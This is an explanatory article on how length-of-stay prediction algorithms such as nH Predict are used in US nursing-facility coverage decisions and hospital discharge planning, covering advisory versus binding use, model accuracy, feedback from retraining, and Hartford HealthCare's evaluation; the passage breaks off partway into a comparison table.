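# Advisory and binding use of clinical prediction algorithms in discharge and coverage decisions

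## What does it mean for a prediction to advise a care decision or to bind it?

Clinical prediction algorithms are computer programs that use a patient's details to estimate what care the patient will need and for how long. Hospitals use them to forecast when a patient can leave, insurers to forecast how many days of rehabilitation they are likely to pay for, and public programmes to work out how much support to fund. A nurse may look at the estimate and form her own view, her employer may expect her to follow it, or the law may require her to. In the United States, for example, reviewers for private Medicare plans use nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is a form and scoring algorithm for home care, and assessors may not change its result.

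### One patient, two decisions

Dolores Millam of Wisconsin broke her leg in a fall in the summer of 2020. After surgery, her doctor told her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks. On 3 August she moved to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, usually for a limited time after a hospital stay. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an algorithm that estimated a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August. A couple of days after that date, she received notice that payment had ended. She still could not put weight on the leg, and staff moved her with a mechanical lift. A speech therapist then noted that she was "not yet safe to live independently". Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported her case in a 2023 series, which is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

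In Millam's case, the discharge decision and the coverage decision differed. In a discharge decision, the clinicians treating a patient decide that she can safely leave a facility. In a coverage decision, a payer decides whether, and for how long, it will pay for care. Millam's therapist could not make UnitedHealthcare pay, although the insurer had no power to declare her fit to go home.

In practice, the end of payment often has the same effect as a discharge, because the patient owes the facility's whole charge for each uncovered day. On covered days, the insurer pays most of the cost. In 2026, a patient in traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, pays a $1,736 deductible, then nothing more for the first 20 days and $217 a day from day 21 to day 100, according to *Skilled nursing facility care* on Medicare.gov. Private plans may set their own copayments.

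The form of the notice adds to the effect. The federal regulation on ending services, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the facility to give the patient the insurer's decision at least two days before coverage stops, along with the date she becomes liable for the cost. So a patient who has not talked with a doctor about leaving gets a dated notice from the staff who care for her. The regulation uses "termination" for both a discharge from covered services and the end of coverage, whether or not the patient agrees.

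Families respond in different ways when payment ends. Millam stayed until late October and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, public insurance for people with little money, while she fought a similar denial. Gary Bent, recovering from brain surgery, went home after his wife had won two appeals and lost a third, and was back in hospital the next day. Ross and Herman were investigating disputed denials, so these cases show what can happen to a patient when payment ends, but not how often it happens.

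### Why an insurer reviews the stay at all

Millam, Walter and Bent all had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (2026), an enrolment brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 55% of eligible beneficiaries are enrolled in these plans. Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) explain in KFF's companion brief on premiums and benefits, also titled *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, that Medicare pays the insurer a set amount per enrollee per month. The amount varies with the county, the health of the plan's members, the plan's quality rating and its estimated costs.

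Medicare does not pay a plan more when a member spends 40 days in a nursing facility instead of 15. Each extra day therefore adds to the plan's costs but not its income, and a plan that shortens stays keeps more of what Medicare pays it. This incentive is a reason to look closely at how plans end stays, but it cannot show that any particular stay ended too soon. Nursing homes have had the opposite incentive. Ross and Herman describe decades in which facilities earned large margins by keeping patients as long as possible and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need. They add that many experts think such patients often do better at home.

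*Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a Medicare Advantage plan to cover Medicare's basic benefits, so the plan may not save money by covering less. But it may check whether each stay meets the standard of medical necessity, which is the clinical need required before an insurer has to pay for care. For post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay, the insurer reviews the request before care begins (prior authorization) and then periodically reviews whether to keep paying for the stay (continued stay review). Freed and colleagues found that 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for skilled nursing stays, while traditional Medicare rarely uses it for any service. A forecast of length of stay is mainly relevant to continued stay review, where the reviewer has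 to decide when to stop paying.

Insurers often hire a contractor for this work. One of the largest is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews post-acute care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over nH Predict, describes how naviHealth divides the work. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, deal with the facility and the family. They can approve coverage on their own but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the file and decides whether to deny coverage. According to the filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, some 1,500 of whom work on continued stays, and about 122 medical directors. This is a defendant's account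 and rests on declarations by its own staff.

### A prediction, a criterion and a decision

Arguments about these tools go wrong most easily where people run together three things that have different jobs.

A length-of-stay prediction is an estimate based on other patients' stays. Walter's was 16.6 days, roughly how long patients with similar records had stayed. Whether or not it is accurate, a prediction has no legal force of its own.

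A criterion is a condition that must hold for care to be covered. The federal conditions for skilled nursing facilities are in sections 409.30 to 409.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The patient must need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day, though five days a week is enough for rehabilitation where it is not available on all seven. A physician must have ordered the services, and they must be complex enough to need professional staff. An inpatient stay in a skilled nursing facility must also be the only practical way to provide them. Injections into a vein count as skilled care, but help with dressing, eating and using the toilet ordinarily does not. The patient's prospects of recovery are not the deciding factor. Guidance from the Social Security Administration gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer who may qualify with only a few months to live.

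Applying these conditions takes judgement. One example in the regulations is an elderly patient with diabetes and angina who is recovering from surgery on a broken hip. No single task in this patient's care requires a nurse's training, but the care counts as skilled because only a professional could manage all of it together and notice when something was going wrong. Millam was in a similar condition, with a broken leg, diabetes and coronary artery disease. A reviewer who considered her needs one at a time could have concluded that she needed only help with washing and dressing.

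The conditions require a prior hospital stay of at least three days and admission generally within 30 days, and they limit coverage to 100 days in each benefit period. None of them depends on how long similar patients stayed.

A decision applies the criterion to one person on one date. Medicare will not cover a stay unless the patient's doctor or another provider has decided that she needs daily skilled care, but that opinion is not sufficient. The plan makes the decision, and it must consider the doctor's recommendation, the medical history and the clinical notes.

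The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, drew the same lines in a 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. A plan may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but it may not end post-acute care on the prediction alone. The patient must no longer meet the level-of-care requirements when the services stop, which the plan can determine only by reassessing her before it issues the termination notice.

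Walter's case, from 2019, shows how hard it can be to tell an advisory prediction from a binding one. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes from that month recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative". The estimate itself may have been sound, since some patients in any group stay longer than average and Walter could have been one of them. The error was to treat a fact about the group as evidence that she no longer needed care. It would equally be an error to treat a 30-day forecast as entitling a patient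 who recovers in 12 days to the other 18.

### What happens when the clinician disagrees

When the person deciding would have reached the algorithm's answer alone, nobody can tell from her decision whether she is following it. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence either way, because it could come from an accurate tool or from staff who are afraid to depart from it. Telling these apart requires looking at cases where the person deciding thinks the output is wrong.

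In those cases, it matters who may depart from the output, what burdens or risks that person takes on by departing, and who finds out. Use is advisory when the person deciding may depart from the output without permission or penalty. It is binding when the output settles the decision, either because the rules require it or because departing is barred or too burdensome or risky in practice. An override is a human decision that replaces the algorithm's output in a particular case.

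Even without punishment, overriding a prediction can burden an employee who has a full caseload, whether through ten minutes of extra paperwork or a conversation with a manager. She will also think about each override differently if she knows that her supervisor receives a list of them. Disclosure matters to patients too, because they can hardly dispute a forecast they have never heard of. Ross and Herman heard conflicting accounts of what patients are told. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told them that insurers never share the algorithm's report with her clients. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

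### Five degrees, from information to law

Several arrangements fall between advice that can be freely ignored and a legal rule. They can be compared using a hypothetical patient, an 80-year-old woman with a repaired hip. The software estimates that she will need 18 days of care, but her care coordinator, who has read the therapy notes, expects her to need 25.

When a prediction serves as information, the coordinator sees the estimate on a page with the diagnosis and the therapy scores. She approves the extra week without giving a reason for differing from the software, and nobody later compares the length she approved with the estimate.

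A prediction can act as a default. Suppose the software enters day 18 as the last covered day, and coverage stops then unless somebody changes the date. The coordinator can change it in a few seconds without giving a reason. But if she is on leave or too busy with other files, day 18 stands even though no one has judged it right. An end date can also work this way without an algorithm. Under San Francisco Health Plan's *CO 65 Medicare Discharge Coverage Termination*, the plan and the facility agree on the length of the stay before it begins, and the approval letter gives the last covered day.

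*Target with consequences for departures.* The coordinator can approve all 25 days, but each month her manager receives a report on how far her patients' stays ran past the forecasts. Anyone who exceeds a set margin loses a bonus and has to go for retraining. One long stay brings no penalty, but after several in the same month she has a reason to see the next patient as ready to leave.

The coordinator needs a supervisor's approval to depart from the prediction and extend payment past day 18. The coordinator has to send a written case to the supervisor, who has never met the patient. If the supervisor refuses or does not reply in time, payment ends on day 18.

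When a statute fixes the result, the programme funds the number of days the software calculates. The coordinator can correct a mistaken entry, such as a daughter listed as living at home who moved away last year, and run the software again, but neither she nor her supervisor can substitute a different figure. Australian assessors who use the Integrated Assessment Tool are in much the same position.

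Information and defaults are both advisory under the definition above, though a default takes effect whenever nobody acts. A result fixed by law is binding. Targets and approval requirements are harder to classify because the written rules do not show how strictly they are enforced. A target may change nothing if managers never mention it, but it can bind as firmly as a statute if they dismiss staff who miss it. Approval is a formality when supervisors grant every request within the hour, but staff will soon stop asking if supervisors refuse nearly all requests. The order of the list is therefore only a rough guide to severity, and a harsh target may constrain a coordinator more than a lenient approval step. Classifying a real tool requires knowing how often staff tried to depart from its prediction, how often they succeeded, and what happened to them afterwards.

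A company's label for its tool does not establish how tightly the tool constrains decisions. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that staff use nH Predict "as a guide" and that it does not determine coverage. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit that had reviewed such denials for more than two years, told them that it ends up as "a hard-and-fast rule". Each speaks for one side of a dispute. If, as the reporters' documents indicate, naviHealth also set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, the word "guide" was compatible with at least the third degree of constraint.

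The same output can also have different force for different people, and for approvals and denials. Suppose a plan automatically approves every day up to the forecast and sends any request beyond it to a physician, who can approve or deny it. The forecast then binds the plan to approve some days but only advises the physician on whether to deny others. Medicare has a similar one-sided rule, although it relies on a classification of the patient's needs and not on a forecast. Under section 409.30, a patient whom the facility has correctly placed in certain categories counts as needing skilled care until the date of her first Medicare assessment, which may be no later than the eighth day. The category is enough to establish coverage for those days, but a patient outside those categories can still qualify under the ordinary test.

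A forecast can influence when a patient's coverage comes into question even if it has no influence on the physician's decision. UnitedHealth Group maintains in its court filing that only physicians deny coverage, that they do so case by case, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Even if that is entirely accurate, it covers only denials. The same filing acknowledges that care coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a stay, though the choice of date remains theirs. Coverage can also end without a new denial. A plan that approves 14 days has already chosen the fifteenth as the day payment stops, and the federal definition of termination expressly includes an approval that runs out.

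## How are care length and discharge predicted, and how far can a prediction be trusted for one patient?

A forecast of care length can shorten a stay whether it sets the last day of payment or only the date of a review. It is based on the records of patients who have already left care. It can be accurate on average across thousands of patients and still be wrong by weeks for one of them.

### Building a length-of-stay model

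Developers start with records of completed stays, each describing a patient on arrival and giving the number of days she stayed. The usual inputs are diagnosis, other illnesses, age, physical function and living situation. Staff know most of these within a day or two of admission, and each clearly relates to recovery or to the help available at home. Some of the information is in free text. NYU Langone's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes a tool that condenses a long admission note into seven risk factors, including the patient's living situation and ability to perform daily tasks. A second model then uses that summary to predict where the patient will go after discharge.

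The developers also choose how to penalise the model's errors, which matters because a few patients stay far longer than the rest. If they square each error, one miss of ten days counts as much as a hundred misses of one day, and the best single guess is the mean stay. If they use the absolute size of each error, the best guess is the median, which half the patients exceed. In the intensive care records behind *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark for prediction models, the mean stay was 2.7 to 3.4 days and the median was 1.3 to 1.5, so two developers using the same records could arrive at typical stays that differ by a factor of two.

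Software then adjusts the weight of each input until the total penalty over the past stays is as small as possible. Some tools instead find the most similar past patients and summarise their stays. Either way, the developers hold back some patients for testing, since a model can fit old patients closely and still predict poorly for new ones. *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations* (2026) started with 120,354 admissions to a hospital in Antioquia, Colombia. After cleaning the records, the researchers used 67% to fit the model, 22% to test it and 11% for a final check.

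When a new patient arrives, a nurse enters the same details and the model returns an estimate. An estimate of 18 days for the 80-year-old with the repaired hip means that past patients with similar entries stayed about 18 days. It does not account for how her own hip is healing unless someone reruns the model with new scores.

### What is public about nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group lists six outputs of the model in its court filing: the patient's likely gains in function, the intensity of therapy, the length of the stay, the risk of a return to hospital, the help needed from caregivers afterwards, and the settings similar patients went to. It adds that the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

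*Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, Terrell and Gaetano, 2019), a white paper by the company's own staff, describes in more detail how the software works. A user first scores the patient's mobility, daily activity and cognition. The software holds 269 questions but adapts to the answers, so the user needs to answer only 20 to 25. It then compares the patient with matched records, adjusting for function at admission, the severity of other illnesses and one of 17 diagnostic groups. Ross and Herman report that the inputs also include age and living situation. They watched a case manager enter the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The drop-down questions included how much trouble he had eating with a spoon and whether he could read a newspaper. Within minutes the software estimated a stay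 of 17 days.

The tool drew on 4 million patient records that naviHealth had been collecting since the mid-1990s, according to MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018). Ross and Herman reported that the database covered 6 million patients by 2023. NaviHealth told them that the database includes other Medicare Advantage members and details of their location and "social vulnerability", but would not elaborate on its sources or contents.

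In the white paper, Leibensberger and colleagues took their comparison records from a "Best Practice dataset" of the facilities that performed best on efficiency and functional results, and they call the figures that facilities receive "utilization targets". A length-of-stay estimate built this way reflects how soon similar patients left those facilities, which is probably sooner than similar patients left facilities in general. A patient in an ordinary nursing home could therefore stay longer than her estimate even if she is recovering no more slowly than usual. It is not publicly known whether naviHealth still builds its estimates this way.

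The company also has not disclosed the database's breakdown by age, race, gender and income, whether the estimate is a mean or a median, or how often it refits the model. Ross and Herman found no published study of the tool's real-world performance, and naviHealth could not point them to any peer-reviewed test of its predicted discharge dates. The lawsuit may not provide this information, since the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not require the company to produce the data, rules or source code.

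This kind of model can be made public. ePrognosis' *Deardorff Post-acute SNF Mortality and Home Discharge Index*, a public calculator, estimates a nursing facility patient's chances of dying and of going home. Anyone can read its questions, which include the reason for the hospital stay and the number of admissions in the past year. Its developers also state that they built the version for day 7 on data from 426,680 people in traditional Medicare, aged 66 and over, who had been living in the community. A doctor can therefore check whether her patient resembles the people whose data were used to build the model.

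### Days, or the chance of leaving tomorrow

Near the start of a patient's stay, NH Predict estimates how many days the stay will last. Many hospital models instead estimate the chance that a patient will leave within the next 24 or 48 hours, and staff rerun them every day. These daily models can use what has happened since admission, such as that morning's blood tests, a change of medication or the days the patient has already spent in bed. NHS England's *Long stayers risk stratification* describes a prototype for hospitals in Gloucestershire that gave staff both an estimate in days and a score from 1 to 5 for the risk of staying more than 21 days.

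The form of a prediction affects how easily people misread it. A 40% chance of discharge by tomorrow is hard to mistake for a fact about the patient. The estimate in Frances Walter's case, 16.6 days, has a decimal place but no range, so it looks more precise than a forecast made weeks ahead could be. The daily models avoid this problem partly because they predict less far ahead. A forecast in days is more useful to a family that needs three weeks to find a carer or fit a stair rail.

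### Average error, discrimination and calibration

The simplest measure of accuracy for a forecast in days is the mean absolute error, the average number of days by which the estimates are too high or too low. Researchers who predict a category, such as a stay of more than a week, usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). In this example, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who stayed more than a week than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. It measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

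Calibration is how closely the estimates match what happens on average. Of the patients given a 30% chance of leaving tomorrow, about 30% should leave, and patients given an estimate of 17 days should stay 17 days on average. A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated. Doubling every estimate from a calibrated model leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes the estimates twice as high as they should be. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the overall mean is right on average but does not distinguish between patients.

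Most of the published figures concern hospital stays, which are usually shorter than stays in nursing facilities. None of the figures below come from tests of nH Predict, but they show what models of this type usually achieve. Estimates in days tend to be rough. One hospital model in a 2023 systematic review, *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions*, was off by 4.68 days on average. In *SLICES*, models designed to minimise absolute error improved on guessing the median for every patient by only 7% to 12%.

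Ranking works better, although a model with a respectable AUC can still miss many long stays. The Colombian model reached an AUC of 0.82 for stays of more than seven days. At the threshold its developers used, it missed 36 of every 100 long stays, and about a third of the patients it flagged did not stay that long. The Gloucestershire prototype, tested on past records, similarly identified about two-thirds of the patients who became long stayers.

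Predictions for emergency patients also get worse as a stay goes on. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.80 for emergency patients on the day after admission, but only 0.65 for those in hospital for more than a week. For planned admissions it stayed around 0.80. Payment disputes tend to involve patients who are still in care after most similar patients have gone home, and in this study predictions were worst for emergency patients in that position.

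Age makes a comparable difference. *Vital signs and common blood tests improve the predictive power* (2026) tested a hospital model that combines a frailty score with vital signs and blood results. Across nine prediction periods, its AUC ranged from 0.741 to 0.902 for patients under 45, 0.693 to 0.751 for those aged 65 to 84, and 0.636 to 0.653 for those 85 and over. Walter, at 85, would have been in the last group. By contrast, the best model in *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (2025) scored almost the same for men (0.771) and women (0.773).

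A model may also do worse outside the hospital that supplied its data, so researchers value external validation, which tests it on patients from elsewhere. *Hospital Length of Stay Prediction for Planned Admissions* (2024) tested a model on other data and reported an AUC of 0.804 for stays of a week or more, 8% below the figure at the original hospital. Performance can also fall over time, as it did for one model in the 2023 review, which dropped from 0.82 to 0.71 on later patients. Performance does not always drop in new data. The best intensive care model in *Predicting Prolonged Length of ICU Stay through Machine Learning* (2021) scored 0.742 in its original database and 0.747 in a second one, and its calibration held up too. But many models are never tested on outside patients. *Hospital length of stay prediction for general surgery and total knee arthroplasty* (2023), a review of 39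 surgical models, found external validation for four. Only three of the 15 studies behind the 39 models reported any measure of calibration.

Models of imminent discharge have similar scores. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (2024) gives a range of 0.70 to 0.86 for earlier hospital-wide models. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues) reports 0.757 to 0.925 for a set of models that also predicts deaths and transfers. One exception among the earlier models reached 0.92 for discharge within 24 hours. Its inputs included how often staff updated, viewed or printed a patient's notes. Staff presumably do this more when preparing to discharge someone, so the model was probably detecting a decision they had already begun to make. Its predictions are useful to a bed manager but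 are not evidence that a patient is fit to leave.

### What a perfectly calibrated forecast does to 100 patients

In this invented example, 100 patients have identical input data, so a model gives them all the same estimate. The days of care they actually need follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the stays form a bell curve. No stay can therefore fall below zero, and a few are very long. The median is 13.9 days and the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.6.

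- Mean stay: 13.9 × e^(0.6²/2) = 16.6 days.
- Share of patients who need longer than the mean: 1 − Φ(0.6/2) = 38%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Stay that one patient in ten exceeds: 13.9 × e^(1.28 × 0.6) = about 30 days.

The model estimates 16.6 days for every patient. It is perfectly calibrated because the 100 patients together need about the 1,660 days of care it predicts. It would work well for planning staff and beds, although chance alone would typically move the average stay in a group of 25 such patients by about two days either way.

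If the insurer ended payment for every patient at 16.6 days, 62 patients would already have recovered and left. The other 38 would still need care, for a further ten days on average and, for about five of them, more than three weeks. In total they would lose about 390 days of paid care, nearly a quarter of all the care the group needed. The short stays would not make up for this, because a patient who goes home on day 8 cannot pass her unused days to one who needs longer, and the insurer saves money on both.

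Most of these patients would still outstay the cutoff if the model were more accurate. As long as the cutoff is the average, a large minority will exceed it however good the model is. Suppose better inputs halved the spread and left the mean at 16.6 days. The share of patients who outstay the mean would rise to 44%, since a less lopsided distribution brings the mean closer to the median. The shortfall would shrink from about ten days to four and a half.

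The forecast also goes out of date. A patient who still needs care on day 17 belongs to the slower 38, half of whom will need care beyond day 23. An estimate made at admission cannot take this into account, and staff who treat it as current will expect her to leave when the same statistics predict another ten days of care. As Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman, "We cannot know at the admission what will happen later." Leibensberger and colleagues describe a process in which the expected stay changes as obstacles to discharge appear.

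A clinician sometimes knows how long a patient's care must last from information that an average doesn't reflect. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom naviHealth's algorithm predicted discharge after 13.2 days. The patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days beyond that. LeadingAge's members have a financial interest in longer stays, but the length of a prescription is easy to verify, and records of similar patients are not a better guide to it than the prescription itself.

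The forecast can still be useful. If the insurer used day 17 to decide whom to examine, it would examine 38 patients and could stop paying for any who no longer qualified. The harm in the example comes from using the date instead of an examination.

### Why the days patients stayed are not the days they needed

The example assumed that each recorded stay was exactly as long as the patient needed. Real records show only when a patient left, and patients leave for many reasons besides recovery.

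Payment also affects how long patients stay. In traditional Medicare, the daily charge from day 21 gives a patient without other insurance a reason to go home. Facilities respond to money too. Tom Scully, the former Medicare chief who founded naviHealth, said on a podcast that many patients in private Medicare plans used to spend 20 days in a nursing home because the rules allowed it, "just like Pavlov's bell". Leibensberger and colleagues make the same complaint about therapy. Until October 2019, Medicare paid facilities more for providing more therapy. The share of patients in the two most intensive therapy categories rose from 24% in 2002 to 76% in 2012, and the recorded minutes clustered just above the thresholds for higher payment. NaviHealth was collecting its records during those years.

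The type of insurance may also affect how long care lasts. A student's doctoral project, *The Relationship Between Functional Performance Outcomes, Rehabilitation Intensity, and the Potential Effect*, found average stays of 31 days under traditional Medicare and 17 under Medicare Advantage. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may have differed in health, but a model fitted to one group would be a poor standard for the other.

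Other delays depend on whether a place is available elsewhere and on the day of the week. NHS England observes that long-stay patients often remain in hospital many days after they are fit for discharge, for a mixture of medical, cultural and social reasons. If a patient waits a week for a place elsewhere, the record shows a longer stay but doesn't mark the extra week as unnecessary. *Hospital Length of Stay Prediction for Planned Admissions* found that admission on a Friday was among the significant predictors of a stay of a week or more. Reduced hospital activity at weekends is at least as likely an explanation as a difference in the patients admitted on Fridays.

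Short stays can be just as misleading, because some end in hospital readmission or death. Among the Medicare patients in the data for ePrognosis' *Burke Skilled Nursing Facility Prognosis Score*, 19% returned to hospital during the nursing facility stay, and 11% died during it or within 30 days of leaving. Only 4% stayed 100 days or more. A patient sent to hospital on day 6 is recorded as having a six-day stay. Unless a model's developers treat such cases separately, her record lowers the predicted stay for similar patients, even though she left because she got worse. The nursing home trade body AHCA/NCAL accordingly advises readers of its own figures to treat length of stay as a measure of resource use, not quality.

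These distortions affect some patients more than others. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether the patient has family to help, a home she can get into and money for her share of the bill. If poorer patients left early because they could not pay, a model fitted to their records will predict short stays for the next poor patients. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the problem, because the predictions will match the same kind of early departure in the test records. The equal scores for men and women with learning disabilities could hide the same problem. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* describes a false negative as a patient who is sent home early because of the model's prediction when she needs a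 longer stay, but the records show only how long she stayed, not how long she needed to.

Past stays may have been longer or shorter than patients needed. Where nursing homes kept patients for the revenue, past stays overstate need, and an insurer that pays for fewer days than the historical average may be correcting for that. Determining whether stays were too long or too short requires evidence of how patients fared after they left, because the records of the stays alone can't show it.

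### How a tool that shortens stays can confirm itself

Developers usually retrain a model from time to time by fitting it to newer records. If the model has influenced those records, retraining can make its estimates drift.

Suppose payment for the invented patients ends at 16.6 days and anyone still in care leaves then. The 62 who recover sooner leave as before and the other 38 leave early, so the average recorded stay drops to 12.7 days. A developer who compares the forecasts with the records will conclude that the model overestimates by almost four days, and the refitted model will predict 12.7. The next 100 patients are exactly as ill, but payment now ends at 12.7 days, when 56 of them still need care. Their recorded stays average 10.9 days. If that average became the next limit, payment would end for 66 of 100 equally ill patients while they still needed care.

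Meanwhile the tool appears to become more accurate. The original forecast was off by an average of 7.8 days when compared with the days patients needed, but by only 3.9 when compared with the first round of shortened records, because no recorded stay can run past the forecast. No one has to intend the drift, and each retraining looks like routine maintenance.

In practice the slide would be slower, since some patients win appeals or pay to stay on. It would do no harm if the shorter stays served patients well enough. Leibensberger and colleagues report that at one large health plan in the Northeast, stays went from 29% above naviHealth's targets to 3% below them, and the average stay fell from a high of 18.7 days to a low of 14.1. They also report that, over the same period, hospital readmissions fell by 3%, more patients went home and functional results held steady. If so, the plan had been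 paying for days that did its members little good, and a model should learn from the shorter stays. But these are the company's own figures, and the white paper gives no comparison group, so other changes between 2014 and 2019 could explain part of the result.

It is not known whether nH Predict has this feedback problem. The reported size of its database grew from 4 million to 6 million between 2018 and 2023. The database includes Medicare Advantage members, whose stays naviHealth may have managed. The company has not said whether it fits the model to those stays.

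Developers can avoid treating the last paid day as the day of recovery if they record why each stay ended. A stay that ended because payment stopped shows only that the patient needed at least that many days. Statisticians call such a record censored, and survival analysis can account for it. But if payment ends at 16.6 days for everyone, no method can determine from those records what patients need on day 20 or day 30. The developers would have to find patients whose care continued, for instance in traditional Medicare or after a successful appeal, and adjust for how those patients differ from the rest.

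## What happens when hospital clinicians see a predicted discharge date but keep the decision?

A hospital doctor can check a predicted discharge date against the patient's condition and keep the patient longer if she thinks the date is too early. The prediction can therefore shorten stays only by changing what she and her colleagues think or do. Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, uses predictions this way and has measured the effect on its patients' stays.

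### Two dates for each patient

Siwicki (2026), in *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics*, describes Hartford's procedure as told by Daniel Kombert, a physician and executive there. Staff on each unit meet to discuss what is keeping each patient in hospital. The physician then sets an expected discharge date, and the team compares it with the model's prediction. If the dates differ, the team discusses why. The software updates its predictions every morning and marks patients with colour-coded alerts, and more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use it, according to Na and colleagues.

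Suppose on Tuesday a physician expects a man with pneumonia to leave on Friday, but the model predicts a high chance that he will leave within 48 hours. The team asks what is keeping him in the hospital. If he is waiting for a scan booked for Thursday, they can try to get it done sooner. If he still needs oxygen to walk to the bathroom, the physician can keep the Friday date without anyone's approval. If the physician instead plans to send a patient home tomorrow and the model predicts little chance of her leaving so soon, the team has a reason to check whether the physician missed something.

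Hartford mainly wanted to correct excessive caution. Kombert told Siwicki that patients of newly trained doctors stay longer partly because those doctors may be slower to judge them ready, and that unnecessary days expose patients to infections, falls and loss of strength. By contrast, the clinicians in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* tended to overestimate early discharges, which suggests optimism. They also entered a predicted date for fewer than 5% of admissions, and some of the dates had already passed. The models predicted at least as well as the clinicians and could produce a prediction for every patient.

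The AUCs reported for Hartford's models range from 75.7% to 92.5%. An earlier version of the study, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023), shows that the lowest figure is for predicting discharge within 24 hours and the highest is for predicting death in hospital. With an AUC of 75.7% for discharge, teams will routinely see wrong forecasts and need to recognise them.

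### What Hartford measured

The 2023 version compares 15 units that had the tool with 12 that did not, over the same three months of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The average stay in the 15 units rose from 4.76 days to 4.98. But the researchers projected that it would have risen to about 5.65 days without the tool, so they credit the tool with shortening stays by 0.67 days, or 16 hours, per patient. In the later, peer-reviewed version, Na and colleagues estimate the reduction at 0.63 days and expect it to be worth $52 million to $67 million a year to the network.

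This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, which would have made the tool look harmful, but the whole effect depends on the projection. If stays in the comparison units lengthened for reasons specific to those units, such as sicker patients or a local shortage of nursing home places, the method would wrongly count part of that increase as a saving in the other 15.

Kombert told Siwicki that the average stay across the network had fallen by around 5% from the period before the changes, while *Algorithm helps Hartford HealthCare drop hospital stays*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes him as putting the drop at 7%. The saving in the controlled study was about 12% of the projected stay. These figures need not conflict, since they cover different units and periods, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Hartford also has a stake in the result because it co-founded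 the company behind the tool with Dimitris Bertsimas, an applied mathematician at MIT.

Na and colleagues found that doctors with the tool started the administrative discharge process earlier, which could plausibly save 15 or 16 hours. A patient who is well enough to leave at noon may wait until the next morning for a prescription, a lift home or a place in a rehabilitation facility. Staff who start on those arrangements a day sooner shorten the wait without reducing treatment. If the forecast is wrong, they have to rebook the lift, which does far less harm than cutting off payment for a patient who still needs care.

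It is less clear whether patients did as well after discharge. Na and colleagues report that combining the model's 48-hour predictions with doctors' own allows 10% to 28.7% more discharges and fewer readmissions within 7 and 30 days. Those readmission figures predate the tool's deployment, so they suggest that doctors and the model together could identify patients who are safe to send home, but they do not measure what happened once teams acted on the alerts. The 2023 version does not report how deployment affected readmissions or deaths. A patient who went home 16 hours early would lower the average length of stay even if they were readmitted within the week.

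### The prediction and the meeting

Two other evaluations help separate the effect of the software from that of the meetings around it. Levin, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning-based hospital discharge predictions*, added predictions to the electronic patient board on four hospital units. Kutz, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Interprofessional Discharge Planning Using an Electronic Health Record Tool*, tested a planning tool in Swiss hospitals where staff estimated the discharge date without a predictive model.

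| Study | Design | Sample | Change in stay | Readmissions and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* | Units with the tool compared with units without it | 15 units and 12 units | 16 hours shorter than projected | No effect reported after deployment |
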